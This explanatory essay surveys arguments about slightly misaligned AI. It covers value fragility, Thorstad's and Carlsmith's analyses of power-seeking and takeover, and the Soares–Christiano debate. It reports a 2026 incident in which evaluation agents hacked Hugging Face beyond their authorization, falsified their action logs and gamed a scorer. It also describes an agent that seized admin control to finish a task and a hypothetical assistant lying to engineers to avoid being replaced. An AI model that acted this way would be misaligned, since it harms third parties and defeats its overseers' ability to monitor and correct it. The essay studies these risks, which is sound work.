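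But the agents had already done serious damage by then, and Hugging Face responded before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. In the week before OpenAI stopped the test, agents also gained deeper access to OpenAI's infrastructure. People may also have done less to end the attack than the timeline suggests. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same time for reasons METR doesn't know.

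The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which matters for Control because people use these records to supervise them. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All were small tests that were easy to spot, though METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. In the reasoning METR read, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the same method might also fool people.

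OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The incident is some evidence that people can correct a misbehaving AI, but much weaker evidence that they will do so in time, especially if future agents are better at hiding what they do.

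### A wrong goal or a missing restraint?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This suggests that the agents had a slightly wrong goal, which was to get a pass rather than to give an honest measurement of their abilities. But it is equally natural to say that they lacked a restraint against breaking into other people's computers.

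Either correction would probably have prevented the attack. An agent whose only goal was to give an honest measurement would have reported that its task was impossible, and would have had no reason to study the scorer. An agent whose goal was to pass, but which refused to enter computers without permission, might have submitted an improperly obtained flag. That would have given OpenAI a misleading test result but left Hugging Face unharmed.

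Another example from training shows that a better goal isn't always enough. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its "updated" time match a particular date. The agent couldn't set the time through the site, so it took administrator control of its environment and changed the time from there. OpenAI rewarded it for doing so. The post met the instructions exactly, and the only problem was the method the agent used.

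A missing restraint can reasonably be counted as an error in the agent's values, since people care about other people's property as well as about finishing tasks, but it is not a slight error. Many students want to pass an exam a little more than they want an honest assessment, and some of them may look at a neighbour's paper, but very few would burgle the examiner's office. A student who did would differ from the others mainly in lacking concerns that they have, and might not want to pass any more than they do. On this view, the attack is evidence about the danger of leaving important values out, and is weaker evidence about an AI that has all of them in slightly wrong proportions.

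There is some direct evidence that restraints help. After the attack, OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and software from its public coding product and tested how often they compromised systems outside the task. These instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level, although the tasks were still from ExploitGym. Because the instructions and software changed together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the restraint itself.

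How an agent treats a restraint also matters. The original test already had a rule against using any weakness except the specified one, and the agents thought about it constantly. They saw it as something the scorer would check, so they put enormous effort into appearing to have followed it. If they had seen a rule against attacking other companies only as another way to lose points, they might have focused on appearing to follow that rule too.

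## An agent that weights one goal slightly too high

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Under common definitions, this AI is misaligned, because one of its goals differs slightly from what people would want. It might nag people to drink more tea, but it has no obvious reason to overthrow them.

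Thorstad uses the example against an argument with two steps. The first is that people will soon deploy misaligned AI systems, and the second is that such systems would probably pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If a taste for other people's tea counts as misalignment, the first step is easy to accept but the second is hard to believe. If misalignment means something much worse, the first step needs a new defence. The word "slightly" creates the same problem in Error and Fragility.

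### What an agent will give up for power

People who expect AI systems to seek power usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money and power, help with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

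He describes two kinds of error that could make an AI less scrupulous:

- **Catastrophic underweighting:** the AI considers some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should.
- **Rapid swamping:** the AI values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering people.

Suppose a scheme would disempower humanity, worth −1,000 under the right values, and also produce tea-drinking worth 10. An AI that counts the disempowerment as only −5 would go ahead, and so would one that values the tea-drinking at 2,000. An AI that values the tea-drinking at 11 would still refuse, because the scheme's total value would be −989.

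### Tumours, buckets and keys

Thorstad then asks whether training is likely to produce errors as large as these. One worry is that developers reward the wrong thing. In a story from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on them. A real agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head.

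An agent can also learn a goal that works well during training but badly elsewhere, a problem called goal misgeneralization. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees in places with many of them, and caused deforestation when trees were scarce.

Thorstad accepts that such errors happen and that developers may fail to detect them, but he doubts they will be big enough to cause a catastrophe. He finds Russell's story plausible if people have to give a superintelligence its goal as a simple formula, but language models already understand much of what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds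 that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. In cases like the keys and chests, he thinks the range of likely misgeneralizations narrows as a system becomes more capable and learns from more varied situations, much as it does in people.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understands why giving people tumours is wrong. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act, since, as Dung points out, a system can have moral ability without moral motivation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, often wrote that nobody had authorized what they were doing, and did it anyway. Thorstad concedes that GPT-4o is far from the best model, and his argument goes back to an earlier version of the paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. But a newer model would probably answer at least as well, so the age of the evidence matters less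 than the fact that it is only a verbal answer.

Those agents gave far too little weight to other people's property, which looks like underweighting on a small scale. But breaking into a company's servers is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad could fairly say that nobody has shown that errors of this kind grow large enough to cause the latter.

### When there is enough tea

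Rapid swamping is a greater threat than the tea example suggests, because better technology can turn some kinds of very small errors into very large ones.

Suppose that people and an AI both value the loss of human control at −1 million points. People value each cup of tea at 1 point until everyone has had as much as they want, which takes 100,000 cups, and give no value to any more. If the AI values each of those 100,000 cups at 1.01 points and, like people, gives no value to any more, its total error can never exceed 1,000 points, however powerful it becomes, and it has no reason to seize control.

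A second AI values the first 100,000 cups correctly but gives 0.01 points to every cup that people drink after that. In an ordinary year, when hardly anyone drinks more tea than they want, its error is even smaller than the first AI's. It would need to take control to make people drink much more than they want. But if it could make them drink another 200 million cups, it would gain 2 million points, twice what it loses by taking control.

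The first AI is slightly wrong about how much tea is worth, and the second is slightly wrong about when there is enough. Developers might struggle to tell them apart, because training examples seldom include very large quantities of anything. This is probably the best reply to Thorstad, though it shows only that swamping could begin with a small error. A limited amount is enough to satisfy most human desires, and an AI that learns from people may well learn this.

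### Counting the goals that favour power

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to show mathematically that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down for good or settle in any of nine other states, and it values one of the ten above the rest. If we shuffle the ten values among the states, shutdown gets the highest value in only one case in ten. Turner and colleagues concluded that most agents of this sort would avoid being switched off, and conjectured that they would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

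Thorstad objects that we learn little about what a real agent wants by counting shuffled values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

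He also shows that the count is easy to change. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with 91 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return to the other nine. By the same reasoning, the agent would choose to count sheep in 91 of every 100 shuffles. If this new count is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, because a sensible agent would regard all 91 states as much the same, then the original count was a poor guide too.

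This objection weakens the argument from arbitrary goals more than it weakens the near-miss argument, which assumes that engineers have had some success in giving the AI the goals they intended. But the near-miss argument can't rely on the theorem either. A nearly right AI ranks most outcomes in nearly the right order, so a result about randomly shuffled rankings has little bearing on it.

### Is a gain of one percent enough?

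An AI may want to take control even if it thinks people would run the world very well. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith makes its decision depend on five things:

1. How good the best outcome without a takeover is, by the AI's values.
2. How good the world would be once it had taken over.
3. How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way.
4. How likely it is to succeed.
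5. How bad a failed attempt would be.

The first, second and fourth already appeared in the earlier comparison of the AI's chance of success with the value it places on a human-run future. The other two can change the result greatly. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and a human-run future at either 99 or 10. The table shows how likely success has to be before an attempt is worthwhile. If the AI dislikes the means of takeover, it loses 5 points for trying, whether or not it succeeds.

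| | Human-run future worth 99 | Human-run future worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No dislike of the means | Above 99% | Above 10% |
| Dislike of the means costs 5 | Never worthwhile | Above 15% |
| Failure worth −100 instead of 0 | Above 99.5% | Above 55% |
| Both | Never worthwhile | Above 57.5% |

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence could take over very easily and in many different ways. If so, it would be almost certain to succeed, and the consequences of failure would hardly matter. It could also choose the method it objects to least. For example, it might not need to hurt or deceive anyone if it could persuade people to hand over power. If using that method loses it 0.1 points instead of 5, a takeover that is certain to succeed is worth 99.9 points. That is less than one percent more than the 99 it would get by not taking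 over, but the AI still takes control.

This calculation does not rely on Fragility. The AI thinks people would do an excellent job of shaping the future, and people might think the same of the AI. But Fragility adds a reason to expect that people would hate the future the AI shaped.

Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning seems to apply to an AI with very good values. Such an AI might find a lawful and kind way to gain power and expect to do slightly better than people would. He points out that one of the two approaches to alignment Yudkowsky has described would create an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, runs the galaxies, and accepts no human attempt to stop it. That approach would solve the problem of value fragility but make the AI a benevolent dictator.

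But good values may include a strong objection to ruling people without their consent. An agent that cares about fairness, legitimacy and pluralism might prefer a slightly worse future that people choose for themselves. Thorstad's law-abiding professor outside the bank is in this position. The same objection also protects people from the green-tea AI, even when takeover is easy. If that AI's values are right in every other respect, it might rate a human-run future at 99.99 out of 100, losing a hundredth of a point only because people drink too little tea, so any objection to takeover that it weights at more than a hundredth of a point is enough to stop it.

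The danger is greater if the AI's small error is in how it values consent. An AI that cares about consent only when someone explicitly refuses may see nothing wrong with making sure nobody gets the chance to refuse.

### When takeover is hard

Fragility matters much more when success is uncertain, because it applies to the AI's values as well as to human ones. A future that people consider wonderful might be worth only 10 to the AI. If so, the AI would accept almost a 90 percent chance of failure in the first row of the table.

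The drop from 99 to 10 depends on people optimizing hard. If they keep disagreeing, compromising and leaving large parts of the world alone, the future may never reach the extremes where slightly different values diverge. An AI with only short-term goals may not care about those extremes.

Having to share the gains can also remove an AI's incentive to fight people. Suppose no single AI can win, but ten with slightly different values can win together and divide the universe equally. If each values resources in proportion to their amount and finds the other nine shares worthless, success is worth 10 to each of them instead of 100. They expect at least that much from people, so they gain nothing by fighting, even if they are certain to win. Fragility makes each AI more willing to fight people but gives it less reason to join the other AIs.

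People could also make peace more attractive to AI systems by credibly promising to share power with them, as Carlsmith suggests. Some systems might get nearly everything they want from a small share of resources. If a small share gives an AI 99 percent of what it could get from ruling everything, a promise it believes could raise the value of a human-run future to the AI from 10 to 99. An AI that values every additional galaxy as much as the first would be much harder to satisfy.

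Matthew Barnett replied the day after Carlsmith posted the framework. Barnett worries less about takeover than most effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) seem to, mainly because seizing the world by unlawful or destructive means has drawbacks of its own. He said the framework seemed to miss this. These drawbacks have the same effect as the 5 points in the table, even for an AI without scruples. If success is certain, they must exceed 1 point to deter an AI that values a human-run future at 99, and 90 points to deter one that values it at 10.

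### Would a nearly right AI spare people?

An AI could take control without killing anyone. Soares (2023) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and even if it left them alone, they would freeze once it enclosed the Sun or took it apart. People might also build a rival superintelligence. Soares compared people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Most of the remaining horses are there because somebody likes them, and he agreed that an AI that liked having people around enough would let them live.

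Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but with a probability more like 50 percent than 99. He guessed that an AI could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which is also a tiny loss for an AI that can colonize the universe. With so little to lose by sparing people, even a very weak preference about them would decide whether they lived. Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and thought most societies would spend much more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

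He therefore expected most of the danger to come from other situations. AI systems at war with one another might lose if they delayed even a few days. A fairly weak AI might have to threaten or kill people to win. Or an AI might want something that people can't survive, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre.

Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people. He thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, and referred readers to the orthogonality thesis and the fragility of value. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But such an AI might build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us. People who set out to preserve nature might similarly redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

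The two continued the argument under another of Soares's posts. Christiano said that if people wanted to help some weaker creatures and the creatures hated what they proposed, most people would try something else. Soares imagined a slower process in which the creatures agreed to every step but reached an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to their current philosophy. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with more or less random goals might keep people alive and warp them.

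An AI that cares a little about humans may still harm them if it has a stronger conflicting desire. One participant in the debate observed that humanity spends more than a millionth of its resources on animal rights, but far more on eating animals.

People still disagree about how many people an AI takeover would kill. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99 percent of people, then later lowered this to about 20 percent, with a 40 percent chance that it would kill more than half. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly expects a large fraction of people to die but considers literal extinction unlikely, and says that moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't much affect what anyone does. Soares, who has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still answered yes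 when asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill us all, if people build it soon and with anything like modern methods.

Most of this dispute is about an AI that would care about people only by luck, whereas a nearly right AI cares about them because its designers tried to give it their own concern for people. If the welfare of living people made up 1 percent of its values, that would be at least ten million times the share of resources that Christiano thinks sparing them would take. Soares's argument from indifference doesn't apply to such an AI, although a war between AI systems could still kill people before this AI could protect them.

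Errors about whom to care for are an exception. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the debate, suspected that on reflection he wouldn't give beings special consideration just because they were already alive. An AI with values close to those of some moral philosophers might care very much about happy lives but not about whose they are. It could then kill all eight billion people, replace them with eight billion slightly happier ones, and consider this an improvement.

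Apart from errors like this one, the near-miss argument supports predictions of a future of little value better than predictions of mass death, because an AI that cares about people could keep them safe and still waste the rest of the universe. How bad that would be depends partly on what people hoped for. A commenter told Soares that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant galaxies. Soares, who cares mainly about making the future of the universe wonderful, thought most people would change their minds on reflection. If the commenter is right, many people could feel mostly relieved to learn that an AI with slightly wrong values would keep them safe and comfortable, even though they would have lost the power to change its mind.

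## An assistant with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty

Suppose a company that sells kettles uses an AI to answer its customers. The AI's developers tried to make it helpful, harmless and honest, and they nearly succeeded. But the AI counts a customer as helped if the customer goes away satisfied, and a reply as honest if every sentence in it is true. These ideas usually work as well as the right ones. A customer who asks how to remove limescale is satisfied because the instructions work, and true sentences seldom mislead anyone.

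Then a customer asks how long a kettle will last. Most of the company's kettles break within two years, but one has lasted twenty. If the assistant replies that these kettles have been known to last twenty years, its answer is true, but the customer leaves satisfied with a false idea of how long the kettle will probably last.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith uses "schmonesty" for a concept that leads to honest behaviour in training and testing but differs from honesty in certain other cases. The assistant has a version of it. How often this causes trouble depends on how the assistant chooses its replies. Suppose one in a thousand possible drafts is true but misleading, and misleading drafts always satisfy the customer more than honest ones. If the assistant sends the most satisfying draft it finds, the results are as follows.

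| Drafts the assistant compares | Chance that it misleads the customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The assistant's ideas of helpfulness and honesty are the same in every row. In a mild search, it considers only ordinary replies, and those made up of true sentences are nearly always honest. A wider search also turns up the rare drafts that are dishonest even though every sentence is true, and the assistant ranks those drafts higher.

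Even in the last row, the assistant behaves no worse than a slippery salesman. It chooses only among replies about a kettle, and none of these would ruin the future. To cause a catastrophe, it would also need options that affect the whole future and a goal that ranks them.

The paperclip maximizer has a completely wrong goal, but it also tries to use every last bit of matter, has no time limit and follows no rules about how to behave. Someone who starts from that example may overlook that a slightly wrong assistant need not share these other features. Carlsmith adds that a paperclip maximizer could understand the word "paperclip" exactly as people do. Its goal would still be terrible, whereas the kettle assistant has a nearly right goal despite its slightly wrong concept.

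### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much larger errors than the assistant's. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review published the same day as their 2025 book, summarizes the analogy with evolution that the book relies on. Natural selection shaped people in one environment, and it would have been very hard to predict from this that they would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Likewise, developers can't predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful.

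Carlsmith reconstructs the book's main argument roughly like this:

1. Anyone who builds AI with methods like today's will produce systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such a system wants most is a world that people would find practically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system would get what it wants most, because it could take over the world and then optimize hard.
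4. So if people build superintelligence with these methods, the result will be a practically worthless world.

According to *Resources for Chapter 4*, a page on the book's website, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" covers why training wouldn't remove an unwanted drive from an AI trained to be helpful. The first premise implies an answer, which is that a drive is no disadvantage during training if it leads to well-rewarded behaviour, whatever it leads to afterwards.

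Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the hope that AI systems would come to value fairness because cheats get a bad reputation and miss out on trade. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they call hopes of this kind "badly misplaced". One difficulty is that concern for its reputation would give the kettle assistant a reason to avoid misleading replies only when customers would see through them.

The book's argument doesn't depend on a near miss. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book makes little use of the old fragility argument because current technology isn't good enough for "that kind of close miss". He expects an AI whose values look roughly right on the training examples but whose favourite outcome is far from what its developers hoped, rather than one that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music.

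These descriptions could fit the same AI. The kettle assistant is nearly right if we judge it by its everyday replies. But if it could choose any possible world, it might choose one where a drug keeps all customers permanently satisfied, and judged by that choice, its values would be badly wrong. People who disagree about whether an AI is a near miss may therefore be judging it by different situations.

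Yudkowsky and Soares think the extreme situations are the ones that matter. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply to readers who are reassured that current AI systems behave strangely mostly in extreme cases. They argue that practically every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, much as almost all the food in a modern shop would be extreme by our ancestors' standards.

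Carlsmith has doubts about the first premise. Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes, because for most of history nobody had the concept of doing so. Language models, however, learn what people mean by honesty from vast amounts of human writing, before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Knowing what honesty is doesn't make a system care about it, but developers can at least use the concept in training. He also complains that pessimists treat each case of bizarre behaviour, such as that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the lack of more such cases as evidence that it is easy.

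Still, he finds it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives, and in his reply he asks what follows if they do.

### Motivations that have to be exactly right

Carlsmith thinks an older and more general argument lies behind the book's. It claims that AI systems will end up with motivations that aren't "exactly right", and that the world any such system would most want is practically worthless. This is close to the near-miss argument. Its claim about training is much easier to accept than the book's, but its claim about what the system wants is much harder to accept.

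Carlsmith nevertheless accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that very hard optimization for long-term consequentialist goals leads to a practically worthless world unless the goals are exactly right or give significant weight to something that is exactly right. He also accepts that current methods will probably fall short of this standard. He concludes that people shouldn't use these methods to build an AI with such goals and let it optimize without limit, and he denies that they need to.

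Carlsmith's alternative relies on Yudkowsky's distinction between sovereign and corrigible AI. A **sovereign AI** is the benevolent dictator described earlier, with values so good that people could safely let it run the galaxies. A **corrigible AI** has goals that don't exactly match people's, but it leaves them in charge anyway. Carlsmith wants AI systems that don't take over at all, and that follow instructions safely enough to help people with the next problems, including making more advanced AI safe.

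As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail too. So the disagreement is more about whether people can avoid putting an AI in a position to optimize the future than about whether slightly wrong values would ruin an optimized future.

In this debate, "corrigible" sometimes means that an AI lets people shut it down or change its values, and sometimes only that it is safe despite its flaws. Carlsmith notes that people resist anyone who tries to kill or brainwash them, but they aren't trying to wipe out humanity. An AI might similarly be safe in some circumstances without accepting every correction. The kind of AI Carlsmith has in mind, however, would accept both shutdown and changes to its values.

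He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, an AI company, and said he was speaking only for himself.

### A rule about lying and a goal about lies

Carlsmith expects safety to come largely from motivations that apply to actions. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to do is a lie and, if so, doesn't do it, even if it will tell five lies later as a result. An agent whose goal is to keep the number of lies down would tell one lie now to prevent the five.

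Suppose the kettle company is about to replace the assistant with a model that lies constantly. The assistant could prevent this by falsely telling the engineers that the new model has a dangerous fault.

| | Exactly right idea of honesty | Slightly wrong idea of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: never act dishonestly | Doesn't tell the lie | Doesn't tell the lie |
| Goal: as little dishonesty in the world as possible | Tells the lie | Tells the lie |

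Whether the assistant deceives its developers depends on how it uses its idea of honesty, not on the small error in that idea. An AI that understands honesty perfectly still deceives them if it treats honesty as an outcome to bring about. An AI with the kettle assistant's flawed understanding doesn't if it treats honesty as a standard for its own conduct, because a plain falsehood is dishonest by both the correct definition and the flawed one.

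Carlsmith thinks an AI should treat instructions the same way. It should ask whether an action follows its instructions now, and shouldn't try to maximize how often it obeys over its lifetime. If it did, it would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't obey anyone after that.

Carlsmith gives another reason a rule can tolerate errors that a goal can't. A program can recognize unfamiliar photographs of cats quite reliably even if its idea of a cat differs from ours. Asking it for the most catlike image possible is a much harsher test, because the search tends to find whatever is odd about its idea of a cat. He sees rejecting a harmful plan as more like recognizing a cat. An honest person makes sure that what they say is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing they could say.

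Even if an AI did look for the most honest action, a small distortion in its idea of honesty might not be dangerous. The most honest reply and the most "schmonest" one, which best fits the distorted idea, might be very different. For example, one might be unbearably frank and the other a list of trivial truths, but neither involves taking over the world. An AI that optimizes long-term outcomes has a reason to seek power whatever outcomes it prefers. This reason doesn't automatically apply to an AI that chooses the action that best fits some description.

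People have argued for the fragility of value, but Carlsmith hasn't seen a similar argument for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. It would have to show that if one set of motives makes an AI safe, a slightly different set that produces the same behaviour in training and testing would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. He is open to someone finding one. Without such an argument, any case for doom that starts from small flaws in an AI's motives has a gap, though corrigibility may still be fragile.

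### Customers who want results next year

Why would anyone build an AI with long-term goals? Carlsmith considers two ways it could happen, by accident and on purpose.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the accidental route in the book. They argue that an AI with a huge mix of complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. The arithmetic supports this if the preferences are many and independent. With 50 of them, each with a 5 percent chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one is about 92 percent.

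Carlsmith answers that an AI with strange preferences might have only a few of them. It might, for example, care only about some odd version of reward. He also argues that one insatiable preference wouldn't guarantee that the AI takes over unless takeover had almost no downside for it, which he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume is the case.

He takes the deliberate route more seriously. People will want AI systems that pursue results in the real world for months or years, and he agrees that such systems will have some reason to seek power. But there is little commercial demand for an AI whose goals extend across galaxies and to the end of time. Some useful jobs, such as checking other AI systems' work for suspicious behaviour, need no long-term goal.

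Carlsmith also suggests that an AI could pursue a long-term result only because it was told to. Suppose the kettle company tells its assistant to keep as many customers as possible over the next year. An assistant that wants to follow instructions works hard at this, but if the company changes its mind in March, the assistant has no reason to continue. An assistant that cares about the number of customers for its own sake has a reason to prevent the change. Carlsmith compares the obedient assistant to someone who saves children because a virtuous person would, and who may work just as tirelessly as someone who cares directly about the outcome.

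A deadline removes an AI's incentive to fill the galaxies with anything, so it makes a worthless long-run future less likely. But an AI with a ten-year target still has plenty of time to benefit from stealing money or copying itself to other computers, and people could lose control of their affairs in the second year.

Some writers doubt that a very capable AI would keep rules like these, because they expect it to pursue a single consistent set of goals. Yudkowsky has defended this view with coherence arguments. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, three pence poorer. According to these arguments, powerful agents won't let this happen to them.

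Carlsmith replies that an agent with a rule against lying needn't have circular preferences. On Monday it cares about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday about not lying on Tuesday. Its preferences change over time but are consistent at each moment. The agent may lose something, but he doubts it loses enough to matter much. Someone who wants to be more successful usually gains more from a course in public speaking than from removing every inconsistency in their preferences.

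### The nearest unblocked neighbor

A simpler worry is the **nearest unblocked neighbor** problem. When a rule blocks the AI's best plan for reaching its goal, the AI turns to the best plan still allowed, which is often very similar. Suppose the assistant could keep the most customers by lying about the kettles. If the company forbids lying, the assistant says true but misleading things. If the company then forbids misleading statements, the assistant complies but makes it extremely tedious to return a kettle.

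Searching for the best draft can expose the sort of small conceptual error that seemed harmless when the assistant was deciding whether to lie to the engineers. The assistant uses its idea of honesty only to rule drafts out, and doesn't try to maximize honesty. But when it searches thousands of drafts for the one that keeps the most customers, it will tend to find drafts that it should have ruled out but didn't. Every misleading draft in the table counts as honest by the assistant's definition. So Carlsmith's comparison with recognizing cats is less reassuring when the AI has a strong reason to find something that only looks like a cat.

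Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that a slightly wrong rule is a serious problem if people rely on it to restrain some other powerful motive. He hopes for an AI whose pursuit of results and respect for limits both come from a single motive, such as following instructions. If that motive is slightly distorted in unfamiliar situations, the AI may also pursue results less effectively, and so become useless before it becomes dangerous. But an AI might instead come to treat "following instructions" as hitting the stated target while appearing to respect the limits. The distortion would then remove the restraint without weakening the pursuit of results. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 behaved a bit like this.

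A rule also needs the right weight. If lying loses the assistant 50 points and a particular lie would gain it 100, it lies. Raising the penalty to 150 prevents that lie but not one worth 200. An infinite penalty would prevent all lies, but then the assistant might refuse to tell a customer that a parcel will arrive on Thursday, in case the van breaks down. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea for AI systems and that developers will have to find a balance.

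The danger also depends on how many routes to a harmful result are open. Suppose a rule has a 95 percent chance of blocking each route, independently of the others. If the AI has three routes, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one is left open. If it has a hundred, the chance is over 99 percent. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, since an AI that understands why it shouldn't deceive people may reject many kinds of deception at once. But the calculation shows why Carlsmith wants developers to limit what an AI can do as well as what it wants. If an AI has fewer harmful options, its motives can be more flawed without raising the risk.

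Even perfect rules might not stop a superintelligence from taking over, because with countless routes to power, it might find one that is lawful and kind. Carlsmith's case for tolerating errors is therefore strongest for AI systems of intermediate ability. He hopes they will be capable enough to do valuable alignment research while people can still limit these systems' options.

### From safe tests to dangerous choices

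To know whether an AI's rules are good enough, developers have to predict what it will do when it has a real opportunity to cause a disaster. The central difficulty, according to Carlsmith's earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, is that nobody can test this both safely and directly. Testing whether an AI would take over the world is too dangerous if it really could, and if it couldn't, its good behaviour is only indirect evidence.

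Carlsmith agrees that strange motives make the prediction harder. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares too often infer that an AI will behave catastrophically in the situations that matter because it will behave oddly in some situations. For example, the kettle assistant might have a bizarre view of whether novels are lies that never affects what it tells engineers. Or it might behave oddly in an important situation by refusing to act, which would be only a nuisance.

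Yudkowsky and Soares expect the dangerous situations to be very unlike anything in training, because greater intelligence brings new options. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to avoid such a large difference. They could make an AI more capable only while it has no harmful options, test it thoroughly at its new level, and then give it more responsibility. The AI's intelligence would then stay the same as it moved from safe to dangerous situations, and the change might be fairly small.

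This plan requires competing companies to be patient. It also fails if the AI is pretending, because an AI that already wants power and knows when it is being watched could pass every test at every level of ability. Carlsmith says he is very worried about this. His comparison with image recognition doesn't address it, since no one suspects an image classifier of giving correct answers in order to deceive its developers.

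### Coherent failures and messy ones

An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal with great skill should fail in a consistent way. If it fails differently every time, it may not be pursuing a stable goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common.

They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

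Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across repeated attempts at the same task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A share of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a share of 1 means its failures are entirely inconsistent.

A small example shows what this number does and doesn't measure. Suppose three models each try two programming tasks many times, and each task has a single test. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its squared bias on that test is (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

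| | Passes task 1 | Passes task 2 | Average error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Model C | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 90% |

Models A and B fail equally often, but only A's failures are predictable. Model C has the highest incoherence score and is also by far the best model. The score measures how inconsistent a model's failures are, so a model that rarely fails can still score high.

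The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. They usually took at least 30 samples for each question.

Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate, which makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole pattern.

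Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

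Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, that counts against the near-miss argument, because an agent that doesn't pursue any goal consistently can't optimize the future very hard for anything.

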